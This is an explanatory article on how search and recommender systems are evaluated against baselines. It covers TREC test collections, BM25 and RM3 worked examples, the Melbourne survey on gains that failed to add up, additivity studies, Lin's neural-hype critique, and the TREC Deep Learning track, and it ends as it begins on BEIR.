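# Built-in baselines in search and recommender evaluation, and their lessons for AI safety benchmarks

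## How are search engines and recommenders tested, and what is a baseline?

A search engine takes a query and ranks a set of documents, with the most likely answers at the top. A recommender system ranks films, songs or products for a person without a query, based on what that person and others chose before. To compare such systems, researchers run each method on the same stored data, compute a score from its output, and publish the scores side by side. A baseline is a method whose score on the same test serves as the reference point for judging a new method's score.

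Researchers in both fields eventually found that many published improvements had been measured against weak or badly adjusted baselines. They responded with shared benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) and standard baselines, some of which came with the benchmarks. Research on the inner workings and safety of AI models uses similar tests, and simple methods have sometimes matched or beaten elaborate ones there too.

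### Test collections and TREC

Search researchers do most of their testing on test collections. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, describes a test collection as having three parts: a set of documents, a set of "topics" that each describe something a person wants to know, and relevance judgments, which record the documents that should come up for each topic. A topic is more than a query because it describes the need behind the words, and people judge the documents by that need. Someone who types "python", for example, may want to read about the snake or the programming language.

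The design dates from the 1960s, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared ways of indexing on a collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Other groups took up the method, but Voorhees writes that dissatisfaction was growing by 1990. Research groups made no concerted effort to use the same data or measures, and commercial search companies doubted that results from so few documents would hold for their much larger collections. In 1991 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a large collection. NIST proposed a workshop to go with it, which led to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), started in 1992.

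In each round of TREC, NIST sends participants from universities, companies and government a set of documents and a set of new topics, usually 50. Participants run their own systems and send back a ranked list of documents for each topic, with up to 1,000 documents per list in the main task, according to the lecture slides *Test Collections*. Assessors at NIST then judge documents from those lists, and NIST scores every submission against the judgments. The round ends with a workshop where participants share their experiences, according to NIST's *About TREC*.

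Judging relevance takes the most work. The collection for the sixth TREC had 556,077 documents and 50 topics, according to Trotman and Keeler's short 2011 conference paper, *Ad Hoc IR*. That is nearly 28 million pairs of document and topic, far more than anyone could read. TREC therefore uses "pooling". For each topic, NIST merges the top 100 documents from each participant's list, removes the duplicates, and has an assessor read only that pool. Everything outside the pool counts as not relevant. Relevant documents are so rare that a random sample of reasonable size would contain almost none. Voorhees argues that because every system is designed to rank relevant documents first, the pool contains enough of them for a fair comparison in collections of this size. She adds that studies of newer collections, with millions of web pages, cast doubt on whether pooling can produce reusable judgments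 for arbitrarily large sets of documents.

Once the judgments exist, anyone can run a new method on the old documents and topics and get a score within minutes, without an assessor and without taking part in TREC. NIST also distributes the scoring program. However, a later system gets no credit for finding a good document outside the original pool.

Reuse also makes it easy to inflate a score by accident. Most search methods have a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and finding the values that work best is called tuning. A researcher who tunes on the same topics used for the final score will overstate how well the method does on new ones. The accepted practice is to tune on one set of topics and report results on another. In a common variant, cross-validation, the researcher splits the topics into, say, five groups, tunes on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every group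 has served as the test.

### From a ranked list to a number

Studies in this literature usually summarize a ranked list by its average precision (AP). Precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. AP is the sum of the precision values at the ranks where relevant documents appear, divided by the total number of relevant documents for the topic, including any missing from the list.

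Suppose a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them 1st and 3rd. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, since two of the top three documents are relevant. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these two values, (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the system had ranked the documents 2nd and 4th, AP would be (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. AP would also be 0.50 if the system ranked one document 1st and never retrieved the other, because a missing document contributes zero. The mean of AP over all topics is mean average precision (MAP), though many papers also call this mean "AP".

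Three other measures recur. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) allows for grades of relevance. It adds up the relevance values of the documents in the list, counting each for less the lower it ranks, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking. Hit rate, common in recommender research, is the share of test cases in which the system's first few recommendations, such as the first five or ten, include an item that the experimenter hid from it. Root mean squared error (RMSE) applies to systems that predict ratings. It is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

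None of these numbers means much alone, because scores depend heavily on what people searched for. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives a representative good system at the eighth TREC a MAP of only 0.2553 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single system's AP commonly ranges from 0.1 on one topic to 0.7 on another. According to the textbook, different systems' scores on the same topic are closer together than one system's scores across topics.

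A system's score also depends on the collection. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Otero and Parapar (2026) ran a classic word-counting method called query likelihood on four collections and got an AP of 0.1519 on one and 0.3287 on another. Scores can differ even on the same documents if the topics are different. Otero and Parapar got 0.1829 on 50 topics from the Robust04 collection, whereas Lin's 2018 opinion piece, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, reported about 0.25 for query likelihood on the full set of 250. The two implementations may also differ slightly, but these figures can't show that one is better than the other.

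One way to get a reference point is to score a person. Trotman and Keeler took topics that two people had judged independently, treated one person's choices as a search result, and scored them against the other's. People disagree about relevance, so even a careful human scores below 1. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, often scored within the human range, and Trotman and Keeler concluded that little room for improvement remained. That conclusion is bold given the thin evidence, since some of their sets had only four or five topics with two judges. On topics from the fourth TREC, the human assessors did significantly better than BM25, which Trotman and Keeler attributed to how those assessors got their documents. Still, the exercise shows that a score of 0.25 does not mean a system has reached only a quarter of what is achievable.

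The more useful comparison is with another system on the same topics. The developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, kept a frozen copy of the version they had entered in each of the first eight TRECs, then ran all eight versions on all eight collections. On every collection the later versions scored about twice as high as the earliest ones. Year-to-year TREC scores could not have shown this, since the collection changed each year. (The gains that researchers published over the following decade did not accumulate in the same way, by a 2009 survey that Lin recalls.)

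### BM25 and RM3

BM25 is the method that search researchers most often use for comparison. It ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query, with adjustments for how rare each word is and how long the document is. In the form that *Okapi BM25*, from the same 2008 textbook, sets out, the score of a document is a sum with one term for each query word:

```
score = sum over query words of

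        log(N / df)  ×  (k1 + 1) × tf / ( k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) + tf )
```

N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word, so log(N/df) is larger for rarer words. tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and Lavg is the average document length in the collection.

The fraction grows with tf but levels off, so the twentieth occurrence of a word adds much less than the second. The parameter k1 controls this leveling. When k1 is 0, only the presence of a word counts, and when k1 is very large, the score follows the raw count. The parameter b, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula corrects for document length. A long document's counts need scaling down if it is wordy but not if it covers more material, and b is a compromise between the two cases. The textbook recommends k1 between 1.2 and 2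 and b = 0.75 when the parameters have not been tuned.

For example, a collection has 1,000 documents with an average length of 100 words, and the query is "coffee tariffs". "Coffee" occurs in 100 documents and "tariffs" in 10, so with base-10 logarithms their weights are 1 and 2 (the base does not affect the ranking). Document A is a 50-word notice that contains each query word once. Document B is a 150-word article that contains "coffee" eight times and "tariffs" once. In this example, k1 is 1.2 and b is 0.75. For document A, the length part of the denominator is 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.75, so the fraction is 2.2 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 1.26 for both words. "Coffee" therefore adds 1.26 to the document's score, and "tariffs" adds twice that.

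| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 50 | 150 |
| Occurrences of "coffee" | 1 | 8 |
| Occurrences of "tariffs" | 1 | 1 |
| Points from "coffee" (b = 0.75) | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| Points from "tariffs" (b = 0.75) | 2.51 | 1.66 |
| **Score with b = 0.75** | **3.77** | **3.48** |
| **Score with b = 0.5** | **3.47** | **3.61** |

The short notice wins, although the article has nine matching words to its two. Lower b to 0.5, also a perfectly ordinary setting, and the order flips. So "we compared our method with BM25" leaves something out, namely which BM25. Lin tried every combination of 40 values of k1 and 19 values of b, or 760 settings, for a formula with two parameters. (Programs that go by the name of BM25 also differ in their details.)

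RM3 adds a second search to the first. People often phrase a query in words that the best documents don't use, and RM3 tries to supply the missing ones. It runs the query, treats the top-ranked documents as if a person had judged them relevant, and estimates which words are typical of them, with more weight on the documents that match the query best. Then it mixes those words into the query and searches again. Otero and Parapar write the mixture as

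```
P_RM3(t) = λ × P(t | q) + (1 − λ) × P(t | R)
```

where P(t | q) is the weight of word t in the original query, P(t | R) its weight in the top documents, and λ a number between 0 and 1. (Some descriptions attach λ to the new words instead, so the same setting can mean opposite things in two papers.) For "coffee tariffs" the top documents might well contribute "import" and "Brazil". If half of them are about coffee machines, they contribute "espresso", and the second search drifts off the subject.

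RM3 tends to improve results overall. In Otero and Parapar's tests, it raised the AP of query likelihood on all four collections, but the gains varied widely. AP rose from 0.2213 to 0.2920 on Associated Press articles, a gain of 32%, but only from 0.1519 to 0.1587 on a set of web pages. RM3 can also run on top of BM25, and this combination, BM25+RM3, often comes up in arguments about what counts as a fair comparison.

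### Minimum, strong and built-in baselines

Suppose a new method scores an AP of 0.28 on Robust04. That is 11% better than Lin's tuned BM25, which scored 0.2526, but worse than his tuned BM25+RM3, which scored 0.2973. It is also worse than the best system in TREC's own Robust04 evaluation in 2004, which scored 0.3331. All three comparisons are accurate, and which one appears in the paper depends on the baseline its authors choose.

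A *minimum baseline* is a simple method that needs little computation and that any useful new method should beat. BM25 is the obvious example in search. Because it needs no training and runs on an ordinary computer, a new method's failure to beat it is hard to excuse. Beating it doesn't, however, show that the new method is good.

A *strong baseline* is an existing method that someone has tuned to about the best performance known for it on the task. The tuning matters as much as the method, so BM25+RM3 qualifies if its settings come from a careful search but may not if they were copied from another collection. One method can fill both roles, and Lin in effect wants it to. He calls even well-tuned baselines "a minimum threshold" and asks authors to also compare with the best results anyone has reported on the collection. This demanding standard seems right for a paper that claims to advance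 the state of the art. Lin would accept less from a paper that contributes an idea rather than a higher score, as long as the authors concede that their method falls short of the best.

A *built-in baseline* is one that the makers of a benchmark run, publish and supply with it, so that authors do not have to choose or run their own. A classic test collection contains only documents, topics and judgments, so a researcher who uses one has to choose a baseline, find or write a program for it, and tune it. This leaves the baseline to the person who benefits most if it scores low, since a low score makes their own system look better.

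A benchmark's creators supply its built-in baseline, but that does not guarantee the baseline is good. If they tune BM25 carelessly, for example, every later paper that relies on their result will compare against a weak baseline. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) argue in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that findings in research papers are questionable unless they come from standardized benchmarks on which the research community has tuned the baselines extensively.

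### Recommenders and their simple methods

Recommender research relies on records of what people did, such as the films they rated, the articles they saved or the products they bought, rather than on NIST assessors. The experimenter hides part of each person's record, lets the system learn from the rest, and checks the output against the hidden part. In the strictest version, called "leave-one-out", the experimenter hides one item per user, and the system has to place it near the top of a list.

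Recommendation can mean either of two tasks. In rating prediction, the system predicts how many stars a user would give a film, and RMSE measures the error. In top-n recommendation, it produces a short list of n items that the user is likely to want, and hit rate or nDCG measures the quality of the list. A system that does well at one task may not do well at the other, because RMSE counts an error on a film the user would hate as heavily as the same error on a favourite, even though only the favourite belongs on a short list.

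The simplest method for the top-n task is the most-popular list, which recommends the same best-selling or most-rated items to everyone. It is a natural minimum baseline because it ignores the user, so a personalized system that performs worse has gained nothing from personalization.

Nearest-neighbour recommenders go one step further. The user-based kind finds the people whose records most resemble yours and recommends what they chose and you haven't. The item-based kind looks for items similar to those you already chose, where "similar" means that the same people chose both. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, give the similarity of items i and j as

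```
s(i, j) = (r_i · r_j) / ( ‖r_i‖ × ‖r_j‖ + h )
```

Here r_i is a list with one entry per user, which in the simplest case is 1 if that user chose item i and 0 otherwise. The top of the fraction is then the number of people who chose both items, and ‖r_i‖ is the square root of the number who chose item i. The term h, called shrinkage, matters because it keeps pairs with very few users from scoring too high. Suppose 25 people watched one film, 16 watched another, and 10 watched both. Without shrinkage, their similarity is 10/(5 × 4) = 0.5. Two obscure films whose only viewer is the same person get 1/(1 × 1) = 1. With h = 20, the first pair drops to 0.25 and the second to about 0.05, so the pair with more shared viewers now scores higher. The other main parameter is k, the number of neighbours to use. For every dataset, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings of each simple method,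 with k from 5 to 800 and h from 0 to 1,000.

Matrix factorization gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called factors. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A user with factors (1.5, 0.5) and a film with factors (2, 1) give 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, which could be a prediction of three and a half stars. Training adjusts the factors until the predictions come close to the recorded ratings, and the same calculation then fills in the missing ones. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains that a factor may correspond to something recognizable, such as a film's depth of character or its quirkiness, or to nothing a person could interpret.

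Koren and colleagues also wrote that the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, had shown matrix factorization to be superior to classic nearest-neighbour methods. The contest scored entries by RMSE, a measure of error in the predicted ratings, so its results are weaker evidence about short lists of recommendations. Both methods are old and small by the standards of later neural networks, and they need little computation.

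### What interpretability and AI safety benchmarks measure

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent. Their benchmarks measure how well a method does this, such as whether it can detect from the activations that a statement is false, or find the parts of the model behind a given behaviour. AI safety benchmarks measure how models behave and how well safeguards work, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request or how often a monitor detects a deceptive answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to give a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active "features" out of a great many, and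 researchers hope that each feature represents something a person can name. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations or its prompt, the text it receives. A method is white-box if it uses the model's internals, as probes and SAEs do, and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, such as asking the model a question and reading the answer.

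## Why did published gains in search not add up?

Between 1998 and 2008, search researchers published dozens of papers in which a new technique improved the ranking of documents, often by a statistically significant margin. In 2009, Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat, William Webber and Justin Zobel of the University of Melbourne found little sign that these improvements had added up to better search.

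### The 2009 survey

The survey covered ad hoc retrieval, in which a system receives a new query and ranks a fixed set of documents. The four researchers went through every paper from the 1998 to 2008 SIGIR conferences, where many new search techniques first appear, and the 2004 to 2008 CIKM conferences. Whenever a paper tested ad hoc search on a TREC collection, they recorded the scores of its baseline and its improved system.

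*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a July 2009 workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, counted 108 such papers, 87 from SIGIR and 21 from CIKM. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) gives 106. The lower count seems to come from the full version of the survey, *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, November 2009). Hager's lecture slides, *Improvements That Add Up* (2024), list that version's sample as 85 SIGIR papers and 21 CIKM papers. The difference is too small to matter for the findings.

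Published scores on the collection from the seventh TREC, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as representative, stayed flat over the years, whereas accumulating gains would have raised them. Most fell within the upper half of the original TREC participants' scores. A paper's final score depended more on the baseline it started from than on the year it came out. Those baselines were generally weak, often scoring below the median system in the original TREC evaluation. Across all the ad hoc collections, only three papers reported a score above the best automatic TREC run (one that a system produced without human help).

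Terrier, a free search system, reached a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.248 on TREC 7 using BM25 and ten extra query words taken from the top three documents. That score beat all but four of the results published on the collection since Terrier's release in 2005.

Nobody noticed because each paper compared its own "before" with its own "after". Authors also liked to cut up and recombine the TREC data. The survey took in only 11 base collections, yet the 108 papers used 83 different versions of them, so a reader who wanted to line up two papers often had no shared test to do it with. (The four built an online database of results, EvaluatIR, to make such comparisons easier.)

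Armstrong and colleagues defend the best TREC run as a fair target, even though the top entry in a large pool probably owes something to luck. They argue that later authors had ten years and many attempts to beat it, and that only the TREC participants worked without hindsight. Luck in the top run also cannot explain why some baselines scored below the median.

Published scores did keep rising on one web task from TREC 2003, which involved finding the key pages about a broad subject, so the flat trend elsewhere was not inevitable. To check their result another way, the Melbourne group ran five public search systems in 17 configurations on nine TREC collections, and again found no overall improvement (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009, *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*).

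Kharazmi and colleagues raised a more damaging objection, which concerns the length of the queries. A TREC topic has a short title, a longer description and a still longer narrative, and a system can search with any combination of them. Armstrong's charts showed results for every query length against a line for the best TREC run of all, which commonly used all three parts. Many of the published experiments used only the title. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the charts with title-only results and the best title-only TREC score, the picture improved. Papers had beaten that score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them had. (The Terrier run has the same problem, since it searched with titles and descriptions.)

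So the popular claim that the survey showed no improvement in search for a decade is too strong. The survey's finding about baselines still holds, because even among the title-only results, many papers started from a weak system, and reviewers at the best conferences accepted those papers.

Trotman and Keeler suggest a rival explanation for the plateau, that BM25 already ranks about as well as people do. Two results count against this. Kharazmi and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Cummins and others searched for the ideal wording of each query and nearly doubled MAP. Lin used the relevance judgments to pick the best BM25+RM3 settings for each Robust04 topic, which raised AP from 0.3020 to 0.4402. No real system has those judgments, and settings chosen this way will partly fit one assessor's quirks, but the gap is still large.

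### How two gains can overlap

A technique's gain is additive if it still appears when someone adds the technique to a system that is already good. Gains often aren't additive because two techniques fix the same mistakes.

Suppose a search engine has a mean AP of 0.200 over 100 topics. It does badly on 20 of them because the relevant documents use different words from the query, such as "import duties" for "tariffs". Fixing this mismatch on one topic raises that topic's AP by 0.2 and the mean by 0.002.

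1. One research group adds words from the top-ranked documents, as RM3 does. This fixes 15 of the 20 topics, so the mean rises to 0.230, and the group reports a 15% gain.
2. Another group takes the original engine and adds synonyms from a thesaurus. This also fixes 15 topics, and the group also reports a 15% gain.
3. An engineer combines the two techniques and hopes for 0.260. But 12 of the topics are ones that both techniques fix, so together they fix 18, and the mean is 0.236.

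If the thesaurus group had started from the engine with RM3, their gain would have been 0.006, or less than 3%. Ten more groups could each publish a 15% gain from fixing missing words, but no combination of their techniques would raise the score above 0.240, because only 20 topics had missing words. Adding another technique can even lower the score, because each one brings in some wrong words along with the right ones, and if the right words have already been added, the new technique adds only wrong ones.

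Lv and Zhai argued in 2011 that BM25 penalizes long documents too heavily. They proposed two corrections, BM25L and BM25+, each of which beat BM25 on several TREC collections. In *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*, Trotman, Puurula and Burgess tuned all three formulas on one set of Wikipedia topics and tested them on another. BM25 scored 0.3460, BM25L 0.3501 and BM25+ 0.3556. With the same settings, BM25 beat both on the collection from the third TREC. This is probably because tuning had already reduced BM25's penalty on long documents by setting its length parameter b to 0.3, well below the textbook value of 0.75.

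Other techniques did improve scores. Trotman and colleagues raised BM25's score from 0.3460 to 0.3646 by adding query words from the top-ranked documents. Adding stemming as well, which treats forms such as "tariff" and "tariffs" as one word, raised it to 0.3840. It makes sense that the gains stack, since missing vocabulary and plural endings are mostly different problems.

Armstrong's group had found the same mixed results. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, the group tested different combinations of common techniques in a single search engine, Indri. The gains were additive on average, but how much a technique helped depended on which others were in use. The group concluded that researchers have to confirm additivity case by case.

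### Do gains on weak systems predict gains on strong ones?

Kharazmi and colleagues tested this with newer techniques and far more systems. Their main experiment used diversification, which reorders search results so that the top ones cover several meanings or aspects of a query, such as both the snake and the programming language for "python".

Their baselines were 71 runs that participants had submitted to TREC's web track from 2009 to 2011, none of which used diversification as far as the participants' reports showed. They divided the range of scores on their main measure, a version of nDCG that rewards variety, into three equal bands, which gave 19 weak runs, 42 medium runs and 10 strong ones. Then they applied nine versions of six diversification methods to the top 100 documents of every run and tested whether each run's score changed significantly.

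| Method | Weak runs improved | Medium runs improved | Strong runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD, with TREC's own list of subtopics | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| IA-Select, with TREC's own list of subtopics | 95% | 69% | 30% |
| xQuAD, with subtopics from a web directory | 26% | 5% | 0% |
| Facility location analysis, with no subtopics | 42% | 17% | 0% |

xQuAD would almost always have produced a publishable result on a weak run, but almost never on a strong one. It also had the advantage of using TREC's subtopics, which draw on the relevance judgments. The methods that didn't use these subtopics improved none of the strong runs and made as many as 80% of the strong runs significantly worse.

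Even the strong runs had room to become more diverse. Kharazmi and colleagues reordered each run's top 100 documents as well as the judgments allowed, and these ideal lists scored 24% higher on average than the diversified ones, for strong runs too. Each run also covered only fifty topics, so a small but real gain could easily miss significance. That could account for some of the zeros in the table, but not for the significant losses.

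A second dataset showed much the same pattern. Severyn and others had applied a technique based on sentence structure to thirty systems that searched Twitter posts. It nearly always helped the weaker systems but never significantly helped the strongest, and two of its three versions significantly harmed some of them.

Testing a technique on several weak baselines helped a little. If it significantly improved at least three quarters of the weak runs, Kharazmi and colleagues could be fairly confident that it would not make a strong run worse, but they still could not predict that it would improve one.

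The story has a twist, though. xQuAD scores a document roughly like this:

```
score = (1 − λ) × relevance to the query
        + λ × coverage of subtopics not yet covered
```

Kharazmi and colleagues used the same value of λ, 0.9, for every run. That gives the relevance score a tenth of the weight, which does little harm if the original ranking is poor but a lot if it is good. Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, first repeated the experiment with λ at 0.9 and got similar results, with xQuAD improving 3 of the 10 strong runs. When they tuned λ separately for each run, xQuAD improved 7 of the 10.

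Akcay and colleagues also found that the source of the relevance scores mattered. Kharazmi and colleagues had calculated relevance with BM25, even for runs whose own scoring was better. When Akcay and colleagues also used BM25, xQuAD improved only 3 strong runs, even with a separately tuned λ.

Part of the failure therefore came from how the experimenters had set up the new technique, which they had neglected more than the baseline, the reverse of the usual problem. Akcay and colleagues tested only methods that used TREC's subtopics, so their result does not show that the methods that had harmed strong runs can improve them. It does rule out the claim that additivity "almost never" occurs. Researchers have to test whether a gain carries over to a strong system, with both the new method and the baseline properly tuned.

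### Neural rankers and Robust04

By 2018 search researchers had moved on to neural networks, and Lin suspected that they were repeating the old mistake. He compared the Robust04 results of two recent papers from leading conferences, whose authors he left anonymous, with those of a carefully tuned BM25+RM3. For each comparison he used the paper's own split of topics into training and test sets.

| | Best non-neural baseline in the paper (AP) | Best neural model in the paper (AP) | Lin's tuned BM25+RM3 (AP) |
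|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.2865 | 0.2971 | 0.2973 |
| Paper 2 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.2991 |

Paper 1 included reasonable baselines. Its query likelihood baseline scored 0.2499, practically the same as Lin's 0.2496, and it also included RM3. But Paper 1 built RM3 on query likelihood, while Lin built it on BM25 and tuned the combination. Lin's version was enough to eliminate the reported gain in AP, although the neural model kept a small lead in the precision of the top 20 documents. Lin did not have the original runs, so he could not test either difference for significance.

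Paper 2 compared its models only with two versions of BM25, which it called "very strong", but both scored below Lin's tuned BM25. Its main experiments used a different collection, though, and it achieved its aim of improving on earlier neural models.

Lin acknowledged that two hand-picked papers can show that weak comparisons still happened but not how often, and he then helped to count them. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) searched eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for every paper with results on Robust04, and added a few from Google Scholar. They could extract an AP score from 109 papers, and recorded each paper's baseline and best result.

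In 36 of the papers (33%), the baseline scored below 0.258, the median of the title-only runs at TREC in 2004. In 65 (60%), even the best result scored below RM3 with its default settings in Anserini, the open-source toolkit that Lin's group develops. Only 6 papers (5.5%) beat the best TREC run, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009, and scores showed no clear upward trend.

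The 18 neural papers looked no better than the rest. Eight had a baseline under the TREC median, and 12 had a best result below untuned RM3. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or theory rather than raising scores, so the percentages overstate how often attempts to raise scores failed. Lin is also a co-author here, so this is not a fully independent check on his opinion piece, but the group published the full list of papers and scores so others can check them.

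Yang and colleagues then tested additivity directly. They used each of five neural models from MatchZoo, a public toolkit, to rerank the output of a tuned BM25+RM3. Each document's final score was a weighted average of its neural and RM3 scores, with the weight chosen on separate topics. A useless model should therefore get a weight near zero and barely change the ranking.

That is roughly what happened to four of the five models. In the setup that matched Paper 2, BM25+RM3 had an AP of 0.3033 alone and between 0.2995 and 0.3051 with these four models. The exception was DRMM, a 2016 model that learns from how closely a document's words match the query's. It raised AP to 0.3152, a gain that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several models.

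DRMM shows that a gain can be partly additive. In the original paper, it scored 0.279 against 0.255 for plain BM25, a gain of 0.024. Added to the strong baseline, it gained 0.012, so someone who already had a good search engine would get about half of the published improvement.

### Is the criticism fair to neural methods?

Most of this evidence comes from one collection of news articles, Robust04. Lin defends relying on it by arguing that it is among the best-judged collections available, with 250 topics where most have fifty, and says he would be surprised if other collections changed the general picture. His argument is reasonable for searches of news text but weaker for search in general, because scores on the 2003 web task kept rising while those on the ad hoc collections did not. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusions to Robust04.

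A more serious gap is the lack of click data. Commercial search engines record which results people choose and can train neural networks on millions of these choices, whereas Robust04 has judgments for only a few hundred topics. Lin concedes that networks trained on clicks may well do much better. He calls such models "unscientific" because outsiders cannot get the data to check them, but a result that is hard to verify may still be true. His comparison with other language tasks is a stronger argument, because neural networks had already brought clear gains there with modest amounts of data. If the networks captured the meaning of a text, as their designers hoped, they should have improved search without click logs too.

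The results for the five models leave room for a milder reading. DRMM relies on matching words, while three of the four that failed try to match meanings and the fourth mixes the two approaches. Yang and colleagues suggest that TREC judgments may simply be too few to train a model of meaning. On that view the networks lacked data, and the evidence tells us little about what they could do with more. (Lin recanted his scepticism in 2019.)

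A new approach can also be valuable before it beats existing ones. When researchers brought statistical language models into search in the 1990s, it was unclear at first whether they beat BM25, but they gave the field new ways to think about ranking. Lin accepts this argument, but DRMM is a better example than any he gives. In its original paper it scored 0.279, below untuned RM3, so a reviewer who insisted on a record score would have rejected it. It later turned out to be the only one of the five models that added any improvement.

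### Why BM25 alone is too weak a comparison

BM25 uses only the words the person typed, and researchers have long known how to improve on it. RM3, a 2004 method that needs no training data, raised the AP of Lin's tuned BM25 on Robust04 by 18%. The best model in Paper 2 beat plain BM25 but scored well below tuned BM25 with RM3.

The design of many neural rankers also makes BM25 easier to beat. These rankers reorder BM25's list of results and mix BM25's own score into the final one. Lin notes that BM25's score often gets most of the weight. The comparison is then between BM25 plus something else and BM25 alone, and the combined system would have to go badly wrong to score lower than BM25 alone.

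Kharazmi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their 71 runs. Runs that used BM25 with default settings fell into the weak band, where nearly everything looked like an improvement and those improvements predicted little. The strong band contained systems that learned from many features of a page, including the text of links pointing to it. Kharazmi and colleagues also checked the baselines in seven papers on diversification from SIGIR conferences between 2010 and 2012, and found 44% in the weak band, 56% in the medium band, and none in the strong band.

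They conclude that researchers should compare a new technique with the state of the art. This is not always possible. Akcay and colleagues point out that some of the strongest TREC runs relied on private data or on web resources that have since disappeared, and they consider a medium baseline acceptable when no strong one is available. The strongest system is also not always the most informative comparison. If a new method differs from it in ten ways, comparing their scores does not show which of the ten caused the gap.

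The simplest way to get both kinds of information is to run a strong system with and without the new technique, as Yang and colleagues did. Their system was free software, and training DRMM to run on top of it took about a minute on a single graphics card.

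## What happened once benchmarks shipped with BM25 scores?

In December 2019, a year after accusing neural search researchers of beating weak baselines, Jimmy Lin wrote *The neural hype, justified!*, a short piece in the newsletter *SIGIR Forum*, to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". He changed his mind because of BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of ordinary text and released in October 2018. According to Keyaki (2022), a Japanese commentary on the article, Lin now accepted that BERT and its relatives had substantially improved search.

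The evidence included results on Robust04, the collection behind his original complaint. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey that Lin co-wrote, gives BM25+RM3 a MAP of 0.2903 there. Birch, a ranker that uses BERT to score the sentences of a document, reached 0.3300 in one configuration. In an ablation experiment, which removes part of a method to see how much that part contributed, the score fell to 0.3101 but was still significantly above the baseline. (Even 0.3300 was just short of the best TREC run from 2004.)

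Lin's findings still hold for the older networks, most of which had added nothing to a tuned BM25+RM3. But that baseline had been so hard to beat that a clear win over it convinced even the field's best-known sceptic. BERT also helps explain why the older networks failed. It had already learned a lot about language from ordinary text, so a modest number of relevance judgments was enough to adapt it. As Keyaki points out, this let researchers build a top ranking system without click data. One version of Birch learned relevance from tweets and still beat the baseline on news articles.

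### TREC puts neural and classical systems in the same test

TREC started a Deep Learning track in 2019, partly to settle the argument over baselines. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes two tasks, on whole documents and short passages. The training data came from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search-engine questions, and the passage task had about 503,000 training questions. Fifteen groups submitted 75 runs, which NIST judged after submission, so nobody could tune on the answers.

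The organizers encouraged some participants to submit classical baselines as well. The baselines were BM25 alone and BM25 with each of three methods for adding words to the query, including RM3. All four were run with both default and tuned settings. The scores are nDCG@10, or nDCG computed over the first ten results.

| | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | 0.506 | 0.519 |
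| BM25, tuned | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| BM25+RM3, tuned | 0.523 | 0.549 |
| Best run without a neural network | 0.556 | 0.561 |
| Best run with BERT | 0.765 | 0.726 |

The best BERT run beat the best classical run by 37% on passages and 29% on documents, and it scored higher on 36 of the 43 document queries. Extra tuning of BM25 could not plausibly close gaps that large.

The baselines also showed which neural runs had not worked. In the document task, at least seven of the 27 neural runs scored below tuned BM25+RM3, and one BERT run scored slightly below plain BM25, a formula from the 1990s. If the organizers had published only the neural scores, readers could have compared the networks with each other but would not have known that some did worse than older methods.

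Craswell and colleagues wanted more rounds before drawing a general conclusion. There were only 43 queries per task, and some participants had already practised on MS MARCO's public leaderboard. Later results also show neural systems clearly ahead on questions like those in MS MARCO. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) gives BM25 an nDCG@10 of 0.512 on the 2019 passage queries and 0.477 on the 2020 ones. The small, 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Embedding scores 0.665 and 0.661.

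### BEIR and unfamiliar data

Few organizations that want to search their own documents have half a million labelled questions, so they need a model that someone else has trained on other data. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this works by running ten systems on 18 public datasets. The datasets cover nine tasks, such as finding papers on COVID-19 or evidence for checking a claim. The systems mostly had no training on the dataset being tested, a setup called "zero-shot".

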